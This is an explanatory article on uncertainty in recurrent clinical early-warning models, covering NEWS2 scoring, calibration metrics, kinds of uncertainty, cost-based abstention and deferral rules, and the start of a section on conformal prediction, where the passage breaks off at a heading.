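# Uncertainty estimation in recurrent clinical early-warning models: calibration, attention and when a model should abstain

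## What early-warning models predict and what their uncertainty means

An early-warning model repeatedly estimates, during a hospital stay, how likely a patient is to deteriorate within a set number of hours. Deterioration usually means death on the ward or transfer to intensive care, though some models target a single condition such as sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) or cardiac arrest. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024), which compared six such tools across seven hospital campuses, reports that up to 5% of hospital patients deteriorate and that delays in escalating their care are associated with higher mortality. A model's estimate helps only if staff know how far to trust it, and a model can be reliable in one respect but not another.

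### From the bedside to the score

On an ordinary ward, a nurse measures breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure, temperature and oxygen saturation, usually every four to five hours (Tóth, Meytlis et al., 2020, *Let Sleeping Patients Lie*). Laboratory results arrive on no fixed schedule because a doctor has to order each test and the laboratory has to finish it. A patient may have three lactate values on Monday and no more until Thursday. The software recomputes the score each time a new value enters the record.

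The simplest scores add up points. The best known is the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), now in its second version, NEWS2. *The National Early Warning Score*, published by the Royal College of Physicians, describes six measurements, each of which earns more points the further it is from normal. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets two more points. The Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) is an older tool of the same kind.

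A patient has a breathing rate of 22 a minute, an oxygen saturation of 95% on room air, a pulse of 104, a temperature of 38.4°C and normal blood pressure, and is alert and not confused. *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), the Royal College of Physicians' chart of points, gives 2 points for the breathing rate and 1 each for the oxygen saturation, pulse and temperature. The total is 5, which is the threshold for an urgent response. *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017) requires the nurse to inform the medical team immediately, request an urgent assessment by a clinician competent in acute illness, and repeat the measurements at least hourly. At 7, it requires an emergency assessment by a team with critical care skills. If the patient's temperature were 38.0°C, the total would be 4, and the nurse would decide alone whether to do more.

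Early-warning scores are widely used, but it is not settled whether they save lives. Edelson and colleagues report that some hospitals had lower mortality after introducing a machine-learned score. However, *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, a study of how well NEWS identifies patients who need intensive care, notes that systematic reviews and randomized trials have found no clear clinical benefit from NEWS or similar scores.

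### How a recurrent network turns a record into a risk

A machine-learned model replaces the table of points with a function fitted to past records and outputs a probability. Many of these models are not neural networks. eCARTv5, the most accurate tool in the comparison by Edelson and colleagues, sums the output of many small decision trees. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* notes that most scores in use came from logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum.

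Recurrent networks take a different route, because they process the record in order. At each time step $t$ the network receives a list of current values $x_t$ and combines it with a summary of everything before, the hidden state $h_{t-1}$. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU) the update is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t, \qquad p_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + c)$$

Here $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate summary that the network computes from the new values and the old summary, and $z_t$ is a gate, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of each entry in the old summary the candidate replaces, from none at 0 to all at 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, which yields the risk $p_t$. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) works on the same principle, with a separate memory and three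 gates. Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns high risk to hours that preceded a deterioration.

Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, built models of this type to predict death or transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours for ward patients at two American universities. The input was 55 variables, with and without medical terms from the notes. Most of the 55 have no fresh value at any given moment, so the researchers carried the last known value forward (for lactate and blood gases, no longer than 24 hours) and filled the remaining gaps with the median of the development patients. This matters for uncertainty because, unless the designers add an input for the age of a value, the network cannot distinguish yesterday's creatinine from one taken ten minutes ago, or a median from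 a measurement.

Intensive care records also have gaps. In *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU*, Sadanandan (2026) gave an LSTM hourly values for 26 vital signs and laboratory tests over 48 hours, along with radiology reports. At least 55% of the hourly values were missing in every test case.

An early-warning model scores prediction windows, each representing one patient at one hour. A window counts as positive if the event follows within the horizon, often 24 hours. Positive windows are proportionally much rarer than deteriorating patients. In the study by Edelson and colleagues, 4.6% of admissions included a deterioration, but their alert figures imply that only about 1.1% of scores preceded one within 24 hours, since even a patient who deteriorates spends most of the stay outside the 24 hours before the event.

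### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 3% of windows precede a deterioration. Suppose also that the alert threshold gives a sensitivity of 80% (the share of those windows that trigger an alert) and a specificity of 93% (the share of all other windows that stay silent). Among 10,000 windows, 300 precede a deterioration, and 240 of these trigger an alert. Of the remaining 9,700, 7% trigger one as well, which makes 679 false alerts. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that the event follows, is 240 out of 919, or 26%. In general, with event rate $\pi$:

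$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot \pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot \pi + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

At an event rate of 1.1%, the same model has a PPV of 11%. At the original event rate of 3%, its specificity would have to rise from 93% to about 97.5% for the PPV to reach 50%.

Real tools do worse than the example. At the NEWS threshold of 5, Edelson and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 51.5%, a specificity of 94.5% and a PPV of 9.5%. During their stay, 31.8% of patients reached a NEWS of 5 at least once. With its threshold set for about the same sensitivity as NEWS, eCARTv5 reached a PPV of 17.3%. Kotula and colleagues' best recurrent model had a PPV of 12.5% at a sensitivity of 52%.

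These figures count windows, and windows from the same patient overlap. A patient whose score stays above the threshold for six hours adds six alerts to the figures but leads to only one phone call if the software silences repeats.

### Ranking patients and getting the percentages right

Discrimination is a model's ability to rank cases by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the seven-campus comparison, NEWS had an AUROC of 0.829 and eCARTv5 had 0.895. AUROC does not depend on how common the event is, so a model can have an AUROC near 0.9 and a PPV of 17% when the event is rare.

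Recurrent networks often have only a small advantage on this measure. Tóth and colleagues trained an LSTM on sequences of vital signs to predict which patients would stay stable overnight. It scored 0.966, while logistic regression on only the last set of measurements scored 0.960. Without the radiology reports, Sadanandan's LSTM scored 0.760, against 0.749 for boosted trees.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match how often patients deteriorate, so about 10% of patients given a risk of 10% should deteriorate. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every risk from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but no patient would cross the threshold for surgery.

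The standard picture of calibration is the reliability diagram. One sorts predictions into bins by predicted risk and plots, for each bin, the average predicted risk on the horizontal axis against the observed frequency of the event on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that the model overestimates risk. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. With $n_b$ of the $N$ windows in bin $b$, mean predicted risk $\bar p_b$ and observed frequency $\bar y_b$,

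$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b - \bar p_b\bigr|$$

Textbooks on neural networks often write the formula in terms of accuracy and confidence, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) does. For risks below 50%, the gap between accuracy and confidence is the same size as the gap between the observed event rate and the predicted risk, since a 3% risk of an event is 97% confidence in its absence.

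The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each risk $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$ (1 if the event happened, 0 if not):

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Now take 1,000 windows, 30 of which precede a deterioration, and three imaginary models.

| Model | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 60% to the 30 windows and 50% to the other 970 | 1.00 | 0.497 | 0.247 |
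| Gives 3% to every window | 0.50 | 0 | 0.029 |
| Gives 20% to 100 windows (20 deteriorate) and 1.1% to the other 900 (10 deteriorate) | 0.79 | 0 | 0.026 |

The model that separates the patients perfectly has very poor calibration. Always predicting 3%, as another model does, gives perfect calibration but is useless, because no threshold can separate one patient from another. ECE does not distinguish this constant model from the one in the bottom row, with which a nurse could check 100 windows and catch two thirds of the events.

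Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) prove in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* that replacing all of a model's predictions with their average never increases its calibration error, whether measured by ECE or by any other calibration measure known before theirs. Averaging puts every prediction in a single bin, where overestimates for some patients cancel underestimates for others. A developer who tunes a model only for low ECE therefore has an incentive to make its predictions vary less between patients.

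The Brier score's expected value is lowest when a model outputs the true probabilities. But the score combines ranking and calibration, and it tends to be low when events are rare. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) lists the belief that a low Brier score indicates good calibration among the common errors. Kotula and colleagues, for example, call their recurrent models well calibrated because their Brier scores are between 0.011 and 0.012. Their alert figures imply that about 1.2% of windows were positive, and at that rate, predicting 1.2% for every window would score about 0.012. The models rank patients well (AUROC up to 0.87), but these Brier scores don't show that their predicted probabilities are calibrated.

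Sadanandan's model ranked windows fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.786, but its predicted risks were poorly calibrated. Its ECE was 0.213 in data where 2.8% of windows were positive, so the predicted risks differed from the observed frequencies by 21 percentage points on average. Its Brier score was 0.076, worse than the 0.027 from always predicting 2.8%. Part of the cause is probably the training objective, focal loss, which Sadanandan set to give extra weight to the rare positive windows.

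Sadanandan then applied temperature scaling, which divides the model's output on the log-odds scale by one constant. With the fitted constant of 0.26, a raw risk of 25% becomes 1.4%. Scaling doesn't change the ranking of patients, so AUROC stayed the same, while ECE fell to 0.024 and the Brier score to 0.030. Sadanandan's conclusion that one number largely closes the calibration gap is too generous, because the constant was fitted on the test data, as Sadanandan acknowledges. The ECE of 0.024 is also large relative to the average risk of 0.028, and a model that predicted 0% for every patient would have scored 0.028 on both measures.

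With ten bins of equal width, nearly every window in a ward dataset lands in the lowest, from 0 to 10%. If half of those windows have a predicted risk of 1% and an observed deterioration rate of 5%, and the other half have the reverse, the average predicted risk and the observed rate are both 3%. The bin then contributes nothing to ECE, although the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that, in general, binning can conceal opposite errors. Bins with equal numbers of windows help. Van Calster and colleagues advise reporting the calibration plot, with confidence intervals, rather than any summary of it.

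Neural networks in particular need their calibration checked. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that networks had become more accurate while their probabilities became less reliable. However, Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, cites later work in which some of the newest architectures were among the best calibrated.

### Two patients, two kinds of uncertainty

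Calibration is a property of groups of patients, but a nurse needs to know the risk for an individual patient. That risk may be uncertain for two quite different reasons.

Suppose a woman on the second day after bowel surgery has a slightly fast pulse, and nobody has measured her lactate or white cell count since yesterday. The training records include thousands of patients like her. Some were developing an infection and others were merely in pain, but the two groups look alike without those laboratory results. The model gives her a risk of 8%, which may be exactly right for patients with this record. The remaining uncertainty about whether she is developing an infection is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from noise or gaps in her own data. More training records would not reduce it, but measuring her lactate and white cell count might.

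Tóth and colleagues' model wrongly classed 132 patient-nights in the test set as stable. When they traced the vital signs back over the preceding 72 hours, they found that the values had stayed largely level and then worsened abruptly during the night, so the record available at bedtime gave no warning. Measuring again overnight would have helped, since a simple alarm at a heart rate above 110 would have caught 113 of the 132.

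The other patient has a disease that the training data do not contain. An example is someone with Covid-19 in the spring of 2020, scored by a model whose training records end in 2019, as those in Sadanandan's database do. The model still produces a risk, because $\sigma$ returns a number between 0 and 1 for any input. The uncertainty in that risk is epistemic, meaning that it comes from the limits of what the model has learned. More or better training data would reduce it.

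Even NEWS2, a hand-made score, had trouble with Covid. It gives two points for any amount of extra oxygen, so a Covid patient whose need was climbing fast could keep the same score. The Royal College of Physicians therefore issued separate advice that any increase in a Covid patient's need for oxygen should prompt a call to a clinician competent to make decisions.

*Before the Clinic* (2025), a set of design principles for healthcare AI, treats aleatoric uncertainty as a reason to evaluate the patient further and epistemic uncertainty as the signal that a model should abstain.

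Epistemic uncertainty can be very large even in models with a high AUROC. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the training sample, the type of model, the tumour measurement method and the source hospital, and applied every model to the same 100 women. Models trained on 10,000 synthetic patients had an average AUROC of 0.93. Yet the middle 95% of their risk estimates for a single woman spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a woman's risk reached the usual 10% threshold for surgery.

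When only the training sample varied, that span was 0.04. Retraining one network several times on one hospital's data therefore captures only the smallest part of the epistemic uncertainty. The spans would probably be narrower on a ward, because 37% of the tumours were malignant, ward events are rarer than that, and Barreñada and colleagues say that rarer events give narrower ranges. But alert thresholds also sit at low risks, where a small spread around the threshold is enough to flip the decision.

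A patient may not have one true risk to be uncertain about. A risk is a frequency in a group of similar patients, and it changes with the variables used to define "similar".

### A risk of 50% and an unknown risk

Suppose 200 earlier patients had records much like the current patient's, and 100 of them deteriorated. An estimated risk of 50% is then well founded and alarming. Now suppose that five networks, each trained on a different hospital's data, estimate the patient's risk at 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%. The average is again 50%, but the networks disagree widely. A screen that shows only the average would show 50% in both cases.

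With no information about a patient, the best estimate of their risk is the ward average of 3%. A prediction of 50% means a risk about 17 times that average, even though "fifty-fifty" in everyday speech means having no idea. Ignorance therefore tends to look like a low score. If a model falls back on the average for an unfamiliar patient, it outputs 3%, which is below the alert threshold, and the nurse sees no alert, just as for a patient who is clearly well.

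A common shortcut measures uncertainty by how close the predicted risk is to 50%. For rare events, where predicted risks usually stay below 50%, it marks the patients with the highest scores as the most uncertain.

### Alert, silence and abstention

For each window, a model that can abstain will raise an alert, stay silent, or mark the window as unscored, as the sepsis model COMPOSER does with the label "indeterminate".

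In some branches of medicine, it is obvious what should happen when a model abstains. If software abstains on an X-ray, a radiologist reads it, as would have happened without the software. On a ward, no one is already scheduled to review that patient at that hour. An alert is also already a request for human review. At a NEWS2 score of 5, staff call a clinician, who then decides whether anything is wrong.

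If abstention also calls a clinician, it works as another alert with less information attached. In the example of 10,000 windows, abstaining on 5% of them could add as many as 500 calls to the 919 that staff already receive. If abstention calls nobody, the patient gets the same care as when the model is silent. The remaining option is for abstention to prompt something that takes less work than a full review, such as repeating the vital signs or getting the missing blood test. The College already offers separate guidance on what to do when a NEWS2 score is incomplete. Whether selective prediction, the policy of scoring only the more certain cases, is worth its extra reviews depends on how much work they create for staff.

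The hardest time windows to handle are those where the patient's risk is high and the record is unfamiliar to the model. For example, a patient with a disease absent from the model's training data may also have a pulse of 140 and falling blood pressure. A rule that abstains whenever the record looks unfamiliar would suppress that patient's alert.

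## When abstaining pays: the decision theory

An early-warning model that abstains avoids some false alerts and missed patients, but it gives staff more patients to review. The basic rule in decision theory for weighing these effects is to abstain when the expected loss from the best available guess exceeds the loss from handing the case to a person.

### Chow's rule and its modern form

C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition, set out the rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong answer carries a loss of 1, a rejected case a loss of $c$ and a right answer no loss. If the machine's best guess is right with probability $q$, guessing has an expected loss of $1-q$, so rejecting is better when $1-q > c$. With two possible answers and an event of probability $p$, the machine rejects if $p$ lies between $c$ and $1-c$. At $c = 0.2$ this band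 runs from 20% to 80%. At $c = 0.5$ or more there is no band, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

Selective prediction describes the same choice without a price for rejection. Let $g(x)$ be 1 if the model predicts on case $x$ and 0 if it abstains, and let $\ell$ be the loss from a prediction. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

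Coverage is the share of cases on which the model predicts, and selective risk is the average loss on those cases. A stricter confidence threshold lowers coverage and, if the confidence scores are informative, also lowers selective risk. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named this the risk-coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) let the user set the risk (the error rate on answered cases), which then determines the coverage (the share of cases answered). They sorted a held-out set of labelled images by the network's confidence, then searched for a threshold that kept a statistical upper bound on the risk below the target. On small photographs in ten classes, their network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it had to answer every time. With a target of 1%, it answered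 on 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The bound fails with probability at most 0.1%, provided that new cases are drawn independently from the same population as the held-out set. Ward data violate that condition because consecutive hours of one patient resemble each other and the mix of patients changes over time.

The error rate is also the wrong loss for a ward. If 3% of windows precede a deterioration, a model that never raises an alert is wrong only 3% of the time, and it can lower that rate further by abstaining on the sickest patients. The loss has to reflect the consequences of each kind of error.

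### When a miss costs more than a false alert

Suppose that a false alert costs 1, a missed deterioration 20 and a human review 0.5. Correct alerts and correct silence cost nothing, and for now the reviewer always reaches the right decision. For a window with risk $p$, the expected costs are

$$\text{silence: } 20p, \qquad \text{alert: } 1-p, \qquad \text{review: } 0.5$$

Without review, an alert has a lower expected loss than silence when $1-p < 20p$, which means the risk $p$ is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. With review available, silence has the lowest expected loss when $20p < 0.5$, or $p$ below 2.5%, and an alert has the lowest when $1-p < 0.5$, or $p$ above 50%. Between those two thresholds, review has the lowest expected loss.

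In general, with a false-alert cost $F$, a miss cost $M$ and a review cost $r$, the model should abstain when the risk is between $r/M$ and $1 - r/F$. This band exists only if $r$ is below $FM/(F+M)$, which is about 0.95 in this example. That limit is the expected cost of deciding without review at a risk of 4.8%, where silence and an alert have the same expected cost and review is most valuable. A rule that reviewed the scores nearest 50% would leave patients at 4% risk with neither an alert nor a review.

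The next table applies these costs to 10,000 windows from an imaginary, perfectly calibrated model.

| Risk | Windows | Deteriorations | Best action without review | Cost | Best action with review | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7,000 | 35 | silence | 700 | silence | 700 |
| 4% | 1,500 | 60 | silence | 1,200 | review | 750 |
| 5% | 1,300 | 65 | alert | 1,235 | review | 650 |
| 70% | 200 | 140 | alert | 60 | alert | 60 |
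| All | 10,000 | 300 | | 3,195 | | 2,160 |

Review cuts the total cost by about a third and missed deteriorations from 95 to 35, while coverage falls to 72%. But staff have twice as many prompts to handle, with 2,800 reviews and 200 alerts instead of 1,500 alerts, so the reduction in total cost depends on the assumption that a review costs half as much as a false alert.

The tools that Edelson and colleagues compared had PPVs below 20%, so with the losses assumed in this example, most of their alerts belong in the review band. The example therefore makes sense only if an alert triggers something more than a review, such as calling an emergency team straight away.

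Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor withholds treatment. Above the upper one, the doctor treats without further testing. Between them, the doctor orders a test and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

### What a wrong probability costs

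This assumes that $p$ is the true risk. If the model scores a patient at 2% when the true risk is 4%, the software stays silent at an expected cost of 0.8, whereas a review would have cost 0.5. If the model made the same mistake on all 1,500 windows in the table's 4% group, the total cost would rise by 450 and staff would miss 60 more deteriorations.

Many errors in $p$ don't change the decision. A patient scored at 10% whose true risk is 30% gets a review either way. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this observation to argue that a rejection rule doesn't need exact probabilities, only which side of each threshold they fall on. On a ward, though, the lower threshold is 2.5%, so an error of one or two percentage points can put a patient on the wrong side of it.

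Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. For two classes, Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, calculated both thresholds from the costs, the event rate and the receiver operating characteristic curve, which depends only on how the scores rank cases. He tried seven sets of costs on a small network that predicted diabetes. In four, rejecting cases did not help, because it gave up the benefit of a correct answer. In the other three, rejection improved the result, though the test set had fewer than 80 patients.

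Chow's rule also does not account for how well founded a probability is. Expected cost is linear in $p$, so only the average estimate matters, and a well-founded 50% leads to the same action as an average of 50% from networks that disagree widely.

Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, added one. Their model for intensive care patients predicts only when

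$$d(x)\,\bigl(\delta - \ell^*(x)\bigr) > \lambda$$

where $\delta$ is the cost of abstaining, $\ell^*(x)$ the expected loss of the best prediction and $d(x)$ the density of similar patients in the data. With $\lambda = 0$ this is Chow's rule. With a positive $\lambda$, the model also abstains on a patient whose outcome looks easy to predict if patients like that are rare. It outperformed existing methods at predicting death and length of stay, including for age groups outside the training data.

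### Recalibrating after training

Developers can often repair miscalibrated scores without retraining the network. They take held-out patients with known outcomes and fit a function that maps each raw score to a corrected risk. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes the three usual choices. With $z$ for the network's raw output on the log-odds scale, they are:

- Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset: $q = \sigma(az + b)$.
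- Temperature scaling, the one-number method that Sadanandan used: $q = \sigma(z/T)$.
- Isotonic regression, which fits a staircase that never goes down as the raw score rises, and learns from the data where the steps fall.

For the patient scored at 2% with a true risk of 4%, Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an offset of about 0.71 corrects the score to 4%. This has the same effect as lowering the silence threshold on the raw score from 2.5% to about 1.2%. Temperature scaling has no offset, so it cannot make this correction without also pulling every other score towards 50%.

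Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that it overfits more easily. Rare events make overfitting worse. At the 1.1% event rate in the study by Edelson and colleagues, 10,000 held-out windows contain about 110 positives, many from the same patients, and a few of these may determine the height of a whole step in the fitted curve. All three methods assume that future patients resemble the held-out ones.

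A single temperature also cannot change how windows rank by confidence. The model's confidence in the likelier of two answers is $\sigma(|z|/T)$, which grows with $|z|$ for every positive $T$. A ward that reviews the 5% of windows with predictions nearest 50% will therefore review the same windows whatever the temperature. In an experiment with language models, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) found that temperature scaling left the risk-coverage curve unchanged.

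In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) measured how far image classifiers fall short of a perfect ordering, in which the model abstains on its errors first. Temperature scaling consistently lowered ECE but hardly changed the shortfall. It can reorder cases only slightly, and not at all when there are two classes. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging can change the order of the cases.

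With unequal costs, however, temperature can change which patients get a review, because the edges of the review band are fixed risks and scaling moves windows across them. Sadanandan's temperature of 0.26 turned a raw risk of 25% into 1.4%, which moves a window from review to no alert. Scaling can also change the order of windows ranked by the expected cost of deciding without review, which is the smaller of $20p$ and $1-p$. Before scaling, a window at 5% has an expected cost of 0.95 and one at 25% has an expected cost of 0.75. After scaling, these fall to almost zero and 0.28, which reverses their order. Rabanser and Papernot count every error equally and say that unequal costs would require a more general analysis. Recalibration therefore matters for deciding whom to review on a ward, although it cannot separate two patients with the same raw score.

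### Waiting for the next measurement

An early-warning model can also wait for more data, because a ward patient's record is still growing. Waiting gives an X-ray model no new information, because the image is already complete when the model scores it. On the ward, though, the patient may get worse in the meantime, and at 3 a.m. fewer doctors are on duty to carry out a review.

Researchers on early classification of time series study when to stop waiting. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020) adds a delay cost, which never falls as time passes, to the cost of a wrong answer. The survey *Early Classification of Time Series* (2024) describes the problem as a special case of optimal stopping, the mathematics of deciding when to act on evidence that arrives bit by bit. In the running example, the lowest expected cost at hour $t$ becomes

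$$V_t = \min\bigl\{\,20p_t,\;\; 1-p_t,\;\; 0.5,\;\; D_t + \mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}]\,\bigr\}$$

The first three terms are the costs of permanent silence, an alert and a review. The last is the cost of waiting an hour, $D_t$, plus the expected cost of the best action after the next measurement.

Suppose a patient's risk at 3 a.m. is 4%. If the software decides now, its best action is to call for a review, at an expected cost of 0.5. Or the nurse can repeat the vital signs at 4 a.m. Suppose the repeat is abnormal in 75% of patients who are deteriorating and 10% of the others. The probability of an abnormal result is then 12.6%, and it would raise the risk to 24%, which calls for a review. A normal result would lower the risk to 1.1%, so the software would stay silent. Waiting for the repeat has an expected cost of 0.26, before any penalty for delay.

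Waiting also delays review by an hour for the 3 in every 100 patients like this one who are deteriorating. If the loss from that delay is 4 for each of them, the total expected loss is 0.38 and waiting is better. If it is 10, the total is 0.56 and someone should see the patient now. The break-even point is about 8, or 40% of the loss from a miss. This calculation assumes that a new measurement arrives during the wait. If the next round of vital signs is at 6 a.m., waiting until 4 adds delay but no information, and the useful step is to request a measurement.

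The same formula applies to a blood test, which has its own price and a longer delay. In *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, Mungan argues that Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds lead to too little testing when a result is a number rather than a yes or no. Their derivation assumes the test has a fixed sensitivity and specificity, but both change with the cutoff, and the best cutoff for a number such as lactate depends on the patient's risk before the test.

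Repeated abstention needs a penalty, or a model could defer indefinitely. Ge, Cortez and Alemzadeh (2026), in *DoC*, trained a language model with such a penalty. The model follows emergency medical conversations and, as each one continues, either defers or names a diagnosis. A wrong first diagnosis gets a worse accuracy score than never naming one, but a model that never names one also receives the full penalty for delay. On 60 transcribed emergency simulations, 76.7% of the model's first diagnoses were correct.

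Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, developed a similar rule for treatment decisions. At each step, their method compares deferring to the clinician now with deferring one step later, allowing for later deferrals. It simulates many plausible models of how patients evolve and defers if, in a large enough share of them, the clinician's decision is better by more than the penalty for using the clinician's time. The method gave a better balance between outcomes and number of deferrals on synthetic and real data. But it needs a model of how patients change under treatment, which is harder to learn than a risk score.

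### When the reviewer can be wrong

The calculation so far assumes that reviewers are always right. If they instead miss a share $m$ of deteriorating patients, the expected loss from a review is $0.5 + 20mp$. At $m = 10\%$, the review band shrinks from 2.5–50% to 2.8–16.7%. Above 16.7%, the chance that a reviewer wrongly dismisses a deteriorating patient makes it better to alert directly. If reviewers miss 47.5% or more, the review band disappears and the best rule is to alert whenever the risk is above 4.8%.

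Learning to defer makes the abstention rule depend on the miss rate, which varies between kinds of patient. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) give the example of a model that recognises unpigmented melanomas poorly. An ordinary rejection rule passes those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. They prove that ordinary rejection is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same for every patient.

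*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the optimal rule when all errors count equally, which is to defer if the expert is at least as likely to be right about the case as the model's best guess. The paper trains the model and the deferral rule together. A simple model trained alone may try to fit all patients and do badly on each group, whereas one trained with the deferral rule can fit the patients whom the expert gets wrong.

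Applying this on a ward is difficult for two reasons. Training requires the clinician's judgement on the cases the model scores, but hospital records contain such judgements mainly for patients whom somebody decided to assess. The theory also assumes that the model's answer is final whenever it does not defer, but on a ward a clinician may dismiss an alert. If that clinician tends to misjudge this kind of patient, alerting instead of deferring helps only if the alert leads to a different response, such as review by a more senior doctor or an automatic blood test.

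### Limited staff and disputed costs

Suppose the staff in the table's example can do 1,000 reviews instead of 2,800. Each review in the 5% group saves 0.45 and each one in the 4% group saves 0.30, so all 1,000 should go to the 5% group. The other 300 windows in that group get an alert, the 4% group gets neither a review nor an alert, and the total saving falls from 1,035 to 450.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that this pattern is general. Whether one fixes the penalty for a review, the risk allowed on the cases the model decides, or the share of cases it must decide, the best policy is to hand over the cases with the highest expected loss, choosing randomly among ties. A shortage of staff therefore acts like a higher penalty for review. At a penalty of 0.9, the abstention band would run from 4.5% to 10%. Fewer people are free at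 3 a.m. than at 3 p.m., so a single band for the whole day will be too wide at night or too narrow by day.

*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes newer work on learning to defer with several experts, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a method for controlling how much work each expert receives.

The costs are open to dispute. Geifman and El-Yaniv doubt that anyone can set sensible ones in many applications, and give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Franc and colleagues point out that errors and rejections may not have the same units. On a ward, an error harms a patient, while a rejection takes up a nurse's time. If a missed deterioration costs 10 instead of 20, the band starts at 5%. If it costs 50, the band starts at 1%. The upper edge stays at 50% in both cases, so changing the cost of a miss only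 changes how many low-risk patients staff should check.

A hospital that fixes the number of reviews implicitly sets a cost for each one. In the example, stopping at 1,000 reviews implies a cost of 0.95 per review, almost twice the original 0.5. Costs also vary. The fiftieth false alert of a night may do more harm than the first if staff have stopped answering, and *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes* (2026) studies the case where the costs of errors and delay change over time. If developers report results for only one set of costs, a hospital with different costs can't tell whether abstention would help it. Results for a range of miss costs and review capacities would be more useful.

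## What conformal prediction can and cannot guarantee

Abstaining by expected cost works only if the model's risk estimates are accurate, or at least on the right side of each threshold. Conformal prediction guarantees a long-run error rate however poor the model is. It compares a new case with stored cases whose outcomes are known and returns a set of plausible outcomes. The guarantee assumes that the new and stored cases are exchangeable, and hourly ward records violate this assumption.

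### From a score to a set of outcomes

Conformal prediction starts from a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual a case would be if it had a given outcome. A common choice is one minus the probability that the model assigns to that outcome. If a window has a predicted risk of 2%, its score is 0.98 for "will deteriorate" and 0.02 for "will stay stable".

To judge whether 0.98 is high, the software needs a calibration set, which is a set of windows with known outcomes that the developers kept out of training. Suppose it contains 199 windows that preceded a deterioration, and 5 of them have a score of 0.98 or more for that outcome. The p-value for "will deteriorate" is then

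$$p = \frac{5+1}{199+1} = 0.03$$

The added ones count the new window itself. If this patient is going to deteriorate, the window is among the most unusual 3% of windows from patients who deteriorate. At a significance level $\alpha$ of 5%, the software excludes every outcome with a p-value of 5% or less, so it excludes "will deteriorate". It then repeats the calculation for "will stay stable", using the calibration windows of patients who stayed stable. If that p-value is 0.60, the prediction set contains only "will stay stable".

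The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration windows. With fewer than 19 calibration windows that preceded a deterioration, the software cannot exclude "will deteriorate" at the 5% level.

With this score, the method sets two cut-offs on the predicted risk. The software keeps the label "will deteriorate" when the risk is above the first cut-off and "will stay stable" when it is below the second. If the first cut-off is lower than the second, windows with risks between them get both labels. These windows form a review band like the one based on costs, but its edges are derived from chosen error rates.

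### One label, both or neither

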